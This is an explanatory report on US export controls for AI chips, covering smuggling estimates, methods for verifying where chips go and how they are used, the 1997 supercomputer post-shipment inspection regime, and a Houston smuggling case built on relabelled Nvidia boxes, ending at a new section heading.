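# Tracking AI chips across borders: shipment monitoring and end-use verification

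## How AI chips are sold abroad and what export law asks of the seller

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold worldwide. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, because it considers them important to national security and to the American lead in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls.

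A licence requirement takes effect at the moment of sale, but the chips can change hands afterwards, and a buyer in a permitted country can send them on. Officials use the term diversion for the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that the authorities did not allow. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that BIS has no reliable way to know where the chips end up after the first export. Shipment monitoring tries to narrow that gap by following goods through customs, freight firms and resellers. End-use verification tries to confirm who holds the chips and what they are used for, sometimes through a visit by officials.

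### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not own the factories that make them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), foundries such as TSMC, in Taiwan, and Samsung, in South Korea, produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contract manufacturers, among them Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble, test and package the products. Most of this work happens in Asia, so a chip designed in California can be made in Taiwan and used in Malaysia without ever entering the United States.

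A server maker then builds the chips into a machine that can be the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds (GZERO Media, 2026). The server maker may sell to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to a company that runs a data centre, which may in turn rent out the computing power. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise said this trade helps smugglers because each resale is an opportunity for diversion, and because manufacturing abroad gives American police and customs officers little chance to step in.

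NVIDIA's accounts show how far apart a chip's buyer and its user can be. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) separates "direct customers", who include server makers, distributors and system integrators, from "indirect customers", who buy through them. It reports revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $27.0 billion that quarter, three times as much as a year earlier. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* (2026), which covers the year to January 2026, attributes 76 per cent of the data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. That percentage is an estimate, because NVIDIA infers the destination of a large share of its sales.

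Nvidia knows some of its end users well. Its engineers help large cloud companies plan their systems, and it requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept in-person inspections. But GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and the American server maker Super Micro are often responsible for these checks, even though they have an incentive to sell.

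### What the controls cover

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Russia. That October BIS issued general rules based on two properties of a chip, its arithmetic performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with nearly the same arithmetic performance but slower connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases of these versions at about 237,000 before BIS blocked their sale in October 2023.

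The current rules depend mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. BIS also considers "performance density", which relates TPP to the chip's area. It has extended the licence requirement beyond China to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Since October 2023, the rules have also required a licence for deliveries anywhere to a firm that has its headquarters in China or a Chinese ultimate parent.

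Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules with the H20. The chip had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but very fast memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Chinese buyers took roughly 1.5 million before the US government required a licence for that chip too, in April 2025. In May 2025 the government announced the withdrawal of a January plan to require licences worldwide, which had never come into force. It granted some H20 licences in August 2025 and one for small amounts of H200s in February 2026. In November 2026 it introduced licence requirements for several Southeast Asian countries.

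Each tightening of export controls made smuggling more profitable, because Chinese buyers still wanted chips they could no longer get legally. Selling a smuggled chip inside China is not a crime under Chinese law.

### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

An export, in the ordinary sense, is a shipment out of the United States, but the legal categories that matter most for AI chips cover what happens later and elsewhere. A re-export is the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a shipment that passes through intermediate countries counts as a re-export to its final destination, so a sale to Shanghai that stops in Singapore is still a sale to Shanghai. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the item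 stays where it is. A Malaysian company that sells the servers in its racks to its neighbour, or puts them to a different use, has made a transfer and may need a licence.

American export law can apply to a sale between two Malaysian companies of a chip made in Taiwan. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* gives four grounds on which an item falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. The first is that the item was produced in the United States, and the second is that it was made abroad but contains more than a set percentage of controlled American content. The other two apply to items bound for specified destinations that are either the direct product of certain US technology or software or made in a plant that is itself such a product. These last two are the "foreign direct product" rules, and they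 can cover chips made in Taiwan because the leading chip makers rely on American design software and manufacturing equipment.

US guidance states explicitly that US-origin items remain subject to export controls however many times they are resold. The rules apply to foreigners as much as to Americans, but enforcement abroad is uncertain because BIS has no police powers in places like Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Its leverage over a foreign reseller is largely civil penalties and the threat of cutting the firm off from American goods. These matter a great deal to an established server maker but very little to a shell company set up for a single order.

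Before shipping, a seller must know the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the reasons for control, and check those reasons against the country of final destination. It must also check the buyer and the purpose, since a sale that needs no licence for its destination may still need one because of the customer. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence, and for nearly all of them the requirement covers even ordinary goods.

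A seller's ignorance of a violation is only a partial defence. Nvidia tells its investors that it may face penalties even for violations it did not know about. Many of the further duties, such as the duty not to sell to a buyer who will pass the goods on to a forbidden user, do depend on knowledge. But the law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the authorities can infer that awareness from warning signs the seller ignored. BIS calls these signs red flags and expects the seller to resolve them before shipping. A reseller at the end of a long chain may meet the duty with a web search and a signed form, which do little to stop anyone willing to lie on the form.

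### Three questions about a chip

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar (2026) sorts the possible checks by whether they establish where the chips are, who has them, or what the holder uses them for. The report covers methods that BIS or industry could put in place within about a year.

Location is the easiest of the three to test physically. An inspector can visit the data centre, though visits are expensive and best kept for risky exports. A video walk-through costs less, but a dishonest operator can stage it or use synthetic footage. A third method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place, which gives the maximum distance between them, but it reveals little while the chips are in a warehouse or a shipping container.

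An exporter can run know-your-customer checks on buyers, searching company filings for hidden owners and for links to parties on the Entity List. Avellar notes that these checks can screen buyers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterward. A company that was independent when it bought the chips may belong to someone else a year later.

The customer's use of the chips is the hardest thing to verify. The near-term method is to compare the stated use with public evidence of the customer's business. A property company that orders a thousand AI chips ought to prompt questions. A real cloud company passes easily, but a match only makes the stated use plausible, because nobody has examined what the chips compute.

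Export law treats a chip's location separately from its user and its use. Moving a chip to another country changes its location, while an in-country transfer changes who uses it or what for and leaves the location the same. Location data can therefore be strong evidence in some cases. An unlicensed H100 in Shenzhen, for example, is almost by itself evidence of a violation. Elsewhere, location is much weaker evidence. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece against compulsory tracking, gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that may be running cloud services for an American company or may belong to an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. Location data also would not reveal a Chinese customer renting the chip over the network, which US rules generally permitted in the spring of 2026.

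BIS cannot put all three questions to every buyer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the agency's whole budget at $191 million and calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling deals were more than double BIS's yearly spending on export enforcement. The government has asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar expects would still leave a shortfall. The report therefore gives much of the checking to exporters and, if BIS were to accredit them, to private auditors.

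### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published figures are estimates from models. Most are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. A newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, and an older A100 counts as about a third of one.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | roughly 17,000 to 780,000 chips |
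| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS modelled two routes, drawing its inputs from press reports on smuggling deals. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server makers and forward part of the stock. Separately, the researchers found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These offers implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

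The fullest attempt to estimate how many chips have been diverted to China is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Epoch blended two estimates. The first started from alleged cases in indictments and journalism, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this figure for false or inflated allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is discovered, with a median of about 25 per cent. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 for 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), and added a margin for buyers who do not use dealers. The medians were 530,000 for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

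The range is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain. The same number of detected chips implies a total eight times larger at a detection rate of 10 per cent than at 80 per cent, and Epoch took its central value from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had nothing closer to use. The evidence is also concentrated in two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch's list. Most of the allegations on the list had not been proved in court when Epoch wrote. Even where chips were diverted, some may never have reached China.

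The three estimates are not fully independent, so their overlap is limited evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk's total contains the CNAS figure, and Epoch's dealer model follows the CNAS approach. The estimates also count chips differently. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch converts them to 103,000 because some are older models. Tavenner's introduction states that smugglers took "over 450,000 advanced AI chips" into China in 2024 and 2025, which could refer to ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents or to Epoch's median of 466,000 physical chips.

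Customs records provide a check that does not depend on dealers' accounts. In a September 2026 analysis listed under Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics can also differ for legitimate reasons, but this gap is very large. At the prices Epoch gives for the Super Micro servers, $3 billion, roughly the size of the gap, would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all routes combined. Documented purchases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026.

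Nvidia rejects much of this. It warns in its annual report that reports of diversion may damage its business "even when unsubstantiated and untrue". Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has argued that the servers are too big to smuggle. That argument is weaker since August 2026, when Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers into China by forklift and shipping container. According to GZERO Media, Huang also says that his company obeyed American law and that, as far as he believed, Megaspeed was not passing chips on to China. Nvidia's objection that allegations are not findings is stronger and applies to most of Epoch's list, but it does little to settle how much diversion goes undetected.

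### Why researchers want chips to be countable

Some of the interest in tracking AI chips comes from compute governance, the study of how to oversee AI through the hardware it runs on, rather than from concern about smuggling. Researchers in this field see chips as one of the few physical means of overseeing AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, examines how rival states could check one another's compliance with a future treaty, such as one requiring safety tests before a powerful model is deployed at scale. It proposes accounting for AI chips rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up so little space that a state could hide them almost anywhere.

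Under the paper's scheme, states or companies would declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they use them for, and a verifier would check that the declarations were true and complete. The paper argues that a registry of every chip is not strictly necessary but would make checking easier. It also argues that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will go wherever detection is least likely. Using unrecorded chips is an obvious way to cheat. The paper concerns AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and even Epoch's lower figure for smuggling into China would be enough for many such projects, although the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

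Avellar regards export control as a way to test methods that a treaty might later need. The methods would not carry over perfectly. Export checks are demands that one government makes of foreign companies, whereas a state that had signed a treaty could open its data centres in ways no smuggler would, or could use its intelligence service to deceive the inspectors. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial benefit. If the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules and let its companies sell more.

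Verifying how AI chips are used is much harder than finding them. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to determining how it is used "a large leap". A complete map of the world's AI chips would rule out hidden clusters, but it would not reveal which models the known clusters had trained or on what data. To determine use, they consider security features inside the chips that log their activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They expect that a determined state could get round all of these until there has been substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

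## Checking every supercomputer: the United States after 1997

The United States has tried once before to check every powerful computer it sold to a large group of countries. In November 1997 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit each machine after delivery. The order covered a few hundred computers a year, far fewer than the number of AI chips sold abroad today, but the department completed only about a quarter of the visits in the first year.

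### Why Congress stepped in

In the 1990s the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's total processing performance. In January 1996 the Clinton administration loosened its export controls, which were based on this measure, and sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. Exporters could sell computers of any speed to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, and almost none to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Tier 3 held 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users in Tier 3, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users. Exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was military or civilian.

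Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later criticised the basis for this change. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the administration had relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that nobody could control such computers any longer.

American computers soon appeared where they were not supposed to be. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the Congressional Research Service, describes two cases. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre. In the other case, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to the Changsha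 Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. That computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

The same month, President Clinton signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which contained new computer controls. He did so despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

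### Notice before the sale

The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in Tier 3, rather than judging the customer on their own. They did this on the ordinary licence application form, which took an estimated 52.5 minutes to complete, according to *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) from the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002). Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of these agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials could not pause the review period to ask questions, as they could in normal licensing. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day, but it remained liable if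 it knew of a forbidden use.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, more than half of them for China. The agencies let 828 sales proceed and objected to 101, and Commerce sent nine notices back as incomplete. Those 101 sales then needed licences. Commerce approved 16, refused six, and returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Exporters had cancelled some of these applications themselves and substituted computers just slow enough to fall outside the rule.

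Nine of the objections concerned customers who had already received American computers without a licence under the old system. GAO took this as proof that the notices were exposing suspect buyers, but the evidence is weaker than that. Four of the nine objections concerned customers in India and followed from sanctions the United States imposed after the nuclear tests of May 1998. An objection also recorded only a suspicion about a buyer, not proof of misuse.

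### Visits after the sale

The second duty applied to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to Tier 3, with or without a licence. Within 30 days of export the seller had to give the bureau the user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number and the model or serial numbers of the machines. American officials then had to check the machines in person.

Commercial officers at American embassies and pairs of agents touring a country or region for two or three weeks made most of the visits. In fiscal year 1998 the touring agents travelled to Russia twice and to Israel, Egypt and India once each. They were instructed to find the computer, read its serial number and check whether anyone had upgraded it. They also asked who could use the machine remotely and for what purpose, and noted whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial business.

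GAO published the results for the first year, which ran to 17 November 1998:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

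Even outside China, officials visited only about half the machines. The act set no deadline for visits, so a backlog built up. In January 2002 a senior Commerce official testified that the backlog was about 700 computers, including some that were by then too slow to need export controls.

The Commerce Department thought it was misguided to check every computer. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999), Under Secretary William Reinsch complained of "wasteful government expense and no improvement to national security". More than half the computers his staff had visited belonged to utilities, communications companies and financial firms. He wanted Congress to let the department choose which computers to check. The department also told GAO that the visits were taking agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper.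 GAO replied that the department could not name any other check it had dropped as a result.

Commerce rated all 104 completed visits as favourable. That total excluded a visit the department had not yet closed, in which agents found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in breach of US rules.

### China's terms

Chinese authorities cited sovereignty in refusing all visits to the 105 computers that arrived before June 1998. That month, around a summit between the two countries' presidents, the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry made an arrangement for "end-use visits" that was not legally binding. According to *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, China regarded American requests as non-binding and believed it could refuse a visit or choose its date. China also held that one of its ministries would carry out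 the inspection, that American diplomats could attend only by invitation, and that no visit could take place more than six months after the computer reached China.

The June agreement also depended on an end-user certificate issued by the Chinese government, but Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999. The agreement therefore did not cover 82 more computers shipped after it was reached. The six-month window for a machine that arrived in July 1998 had closed before the certificate rule took effect.

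The *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Hunter, would have halted computer exports to certain countries until the administration met the 1997 act's requirements. In October 1999, Congress instead directed the president to seek a more open system of visits. Four years later, FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China* reported that the Commerce Department was still asking for routine checks in China.

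GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) described how access depended on the host government. China limited the number of visits each year, whereas Hong Kong let American officials inspect whatever they wished without telling the authorities first. In 2004 the United States and China reached a new End-Use Visit Understanding, which eWeek described as classified. Commerce later relied on this agreement for a programme that gave selected Chinese companies easier access to American goods, because it had no separate agreement with China to inspect those companies. GAO objected that the understanding required paperwork the programme was meant to spare them, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*.

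### What an inspector could establish

A completed visit was good evidence that a computer had reached its stated address, but it showed little about how the owner used it. Energy Department officials told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal. Inspectors could have examined the data inside the machine, but Johnson judged that this would be costly and intrusive and require specialists. In practice the government relied largely on exporters to monitor their customers.

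GAO's 2004 report examined the wider system of checks on all kinds of licensed goods. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002 Commerce made 428 checks, equal to about 6 per cent of the 7,680 licences for countries of concern. Agents made 104 of these checks at the importer's office instead of the user's, and rated 57 of those favourable. In 62 cases they gave a favourable rating without seeing the goods. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics or telecommunications. Commerce officials said no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check. GAO acknowledged that visits might deter some cheating, which these figures cannot measure.

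### The threshold falls behind

Computers got faster more quickly than the government updated its rules. In 1992 it required licences for computers above 195 MTOPS. For civilian buyers in Tier 3, it raised the limit from 7,000 in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999 and 190,000 in 2002. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, three to six times the speed that had triggered an inspection in 1998.

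A 1999 presidential report accepted that computers in the range it proposed to release from controls had military uses, but held that they were too widely available to control. Johnson noted that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. GAO could not assess the claim about availability because the government had not defined "widely available". It also found that officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-market processors instead of actual sales.

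Buyers could also exceed the limit by clustering slower, uncontrolled computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled computers only individually. MTOPS measured each machine's theoretical speed and ignored features such as memory and the connections between processors. Current AI chip rules cover part of this gap through performance density, which makes it harder to escape control by splitting a powerful processor into small ones.

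At first, higher thresholds did not reduce the number of visits, because the act fixed the checking duty at 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1999 Congress tied that duty to the notice threshold, which rose to 6,500 MTOPS early in 2000 and 12,500 that August. President Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, but the House of Representatives rejected it by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. The duty is still law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *High performance computers*, exporters must still report the serial or model numbers of the fastest computers they ship to Tier 3, and any Chinese certificate number.

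For most goods, BIS now checks only a small sample. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against nearly 1.8 million exports. Many of those exports were ordinary goods that didn't need inspection, so the ratio exaggerates the gap. BIS's handling of the checks it did select is more troubling. Its managers learned from the audit that 99 of the 642 checks selected over five years were still open, and that no visit had taken place in 23 of these.

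### How far the precedent fits AI chips

AI chip exports are on a much larger scale. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* put pending exports of the H20 alone to Chinese companies at more than 1.3 million units worth over $16 billion. All American exports of computers and components to China in 2004 came to $780 million. At eight chips to a server, a common arrangement, those H20s would fill more than 160,000 servers, compared with the 390 computers of 1998. One data centre can hold thousands of servers, so inspectors would not need a trip for each one, but they would have to count or sample the servers at each site.

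The controlled item has also changed. In 1998 it was a complete computer that the manufacturer often installed and serviced, and the bureau could demand records of the manufacturer's visits. Someone with AI servers can remove the chips and sell them separately, so finding a server at the right address is weaker evidence against diversion than finding a supercomputer was.

Resale was already a weakness in the 1990s, when distributors were involved in both the Changsha case and the two-computer case. The market for AI chips is larger and more organised. AI Frontiers cites a press report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The chips are small enough to move easily and, at roughly $37,000 each, valuable enough to be worth the trouble.

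The notice requirement would be easier to copy than the visits. Exporters spent less than an hour per sale filling in forms, and officials could stop a doubtful sale before the goods left. CNAS has proposed a notification requirement for AI chips. Lobbyists and some analysts worry about the cost to American industry. Lewis, in *H200*, argues that heavy-handed export controls since the 1980s have often weakened the industries they were meant to protect. The notices of 1998 offer limited support for that fear, since 88 per cent of the sales went ahead without a licence. But notices are less useful when the named buyer is a smuggler's front company, which may look legitimate during the ten-day notice period.

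In 1998 most of the unvisited computers were legal exports to known addresses in China, and Beijing kept inspectors out. By contrast, many of the AI chips allegedly diverted since 2022 went first to buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. If those governments admit inspectors, an empty rack at the declared address is evidence of diversion. Once chips reach China, American officials can visit them only with Beijing's consent, whether they are licensed H200s or smuggled.

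## The Texas case: relabelled boxes and what customs can see

American officials can inspect chips more easily before the chips leave the United States, because they can open the boxes. In May 2025 agents opened boxes at a New Jersey warehouse and found Nvidia hardware labelled with the name of Sandkyan, a company that does not appear to exist. Prosecutors in Houston announced the case that December as Operation Gatekeeper.

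### The buyer and his paperwork

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, bought many of the chips through his company, Hao Global. He and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Fox (2025), a BIS special agent, wrote in the *Criminal Complaint* against another defendant that Hao Global's purchases totaled at least $60 million.

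The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court papers, identified the seller as Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu's first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each), priced at $10.8 million in total. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A sale within the United States needs no export licence or customs declaration, so Lenovo's own questions were the only check at that stage. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu inspected the goods in North Carolina and then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". A courier company took them to New York, flew them to Singapore and sent them on to Hong Kong.

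The next customer was a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. Lenovo therefore received the deposit from a Texan customer rather than directly from Hong Kong. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February. CyberScoop reports that the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information".

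Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The company called the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. The question is fair, since this was a multimillion-dollar sale to a shell company, but the court papers do not show what closer checks would have found.

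### New labels in New Jersey

After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. The logistics firm that handled the goods there received orders listing the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. Before each shipment left, people described as engineers came to "test and inspect" it. In a second *Criminal Complaint*, another BIS agent, O'Neill (2025), alleges that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small New York technology company, hired these people to hide Nvidia's name.

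They organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025 one member asked for measurements so that two new labels would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. By that evening the crew had finished 60 units, apparently baseboards. The new labels carried the Sandkyan name, the description "Adapter Group" and invented model and serial numbers. Agents also found fresh tape over the anti-tampering seals. One worker told them he had guessed from the news that the goods could not legally go to China.

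BIS learned of the pallets on 10 May from a tip. Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant came forward "out of the goodness of their heart". Two days later an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited the warehouse and asked a worker why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes" and did not want to discuss it further. BIS then removed goods worth about $30 million, including 91 H200 baseboards. Even with the hardware in front of them, agents could not identify the part or model of another 23 baseboards because someone had altered the labels.

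The would-be recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and one of them offered $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, head of the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly arranged for six people to check the goods first. They opened the boxes on 27 May with an inventory, and the money arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. Agents detained the goods the next morning when three lorries came to collect them.

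Fox also describes a later attempt to invent an innocent history for the chips. One planning document compared two companies that could pose as the seller. Its author noted that one was a shell that could not withstand scrutiny and suggested building it a simple website. The document also listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices the group still had to fill in. Yuan allegedly pointed out that the existing dates would not fit the new story. People have time to fabricate paperwork if an agency asks for it only after becoming suspicious.

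Agents found a separate batch of 85 A100 chips because an employee of Yuan's company was cooperating with them. They followed the pallet from Virginia to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. The boxes there were labelled "Contactor controllers", and the packing slip named a German company. After the agents' visit, someone changed the documents and booked the boxes on a flight to Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment, opened all 26 boxes and counted the chips.

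Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Their trial has become more complicated because President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the day prosecutors unveiled the case. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed the trial and withdrew his demand that prosecutors hand over internal White House records on the policy. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that prosecutors might need a licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the relabelling as an allegation by prosecutors. Hsu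 faces up to ten years in prison.

### What an export declaration records

An exporter, or a freight company acting for it, must file a declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. It files through the Automated Export System, which US Customs and Border Protection runs. The filer names the American exporter, the foreign recipient, any intermediate recipient and the country of final destination. It describes the goods and gives their quantity, weight, value and tariff code. It also enters the control classification and either a licence number or a code showing why none is needed.

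The system checks whether the entries are complete and consistent, and returns a reference number for the carrier. Customs officers can then select a shipment for inspection, and BIS agents can search the records. Most boxes leave unopened, so in practice the declaration is the exporter's own account of their contents, though lying in it is a federal crime.

After the tip, agents searched the system for the shipping company that sent the relabelled goods abroad. Its filings for "adapters" had begun on 12 March 2025 and continued until at least 13 May. Fox compares what they contained with what agents found:

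| Entry | In the filings | What agents found |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | A company in Colorado | A shared office where nobody knew the company |
| Goods | "Adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board" | The same false names as on the relabelled Nvidia boxes |
| Control classification | Blank | Nvidia's H100 and H200 have a classification that requires a licence for China |
| Licence | "No license required" | No licence or application from the companies under investigation |
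| Destination | An air freight building near Toronto airport | A bill of lading from the same week with a Hong Kong recipient |

These boxes had already left, so the agents did not see the contents, but the descriptions strongly suggested that they were Nvidia chips. The bill of lading, a private contract with a carrier, was more informative than the government's own record. Customs officers could look for such mismatches, but they would need the carrier's papers as well as the declaration.

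Fox calls a blank classification a known method of concealment, but many ordinary goods need no classification, so a search for blanks would also return many harmless shipments. Tariff codes do not help much either, because one code covers a broad class of computer equipment, including both the H100 and permitted chips.

For most goods the declaration also leaves out serial numbers, so an officer who reads that 60 servers went to Malaysia cannot use it to tell whether the machines in a Malaysian data centre are the same ones. There is a precedent for recording them. Exporters of used vehicles must report each vehicle's identification number, largely because of car theft.

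### A truthful packing list

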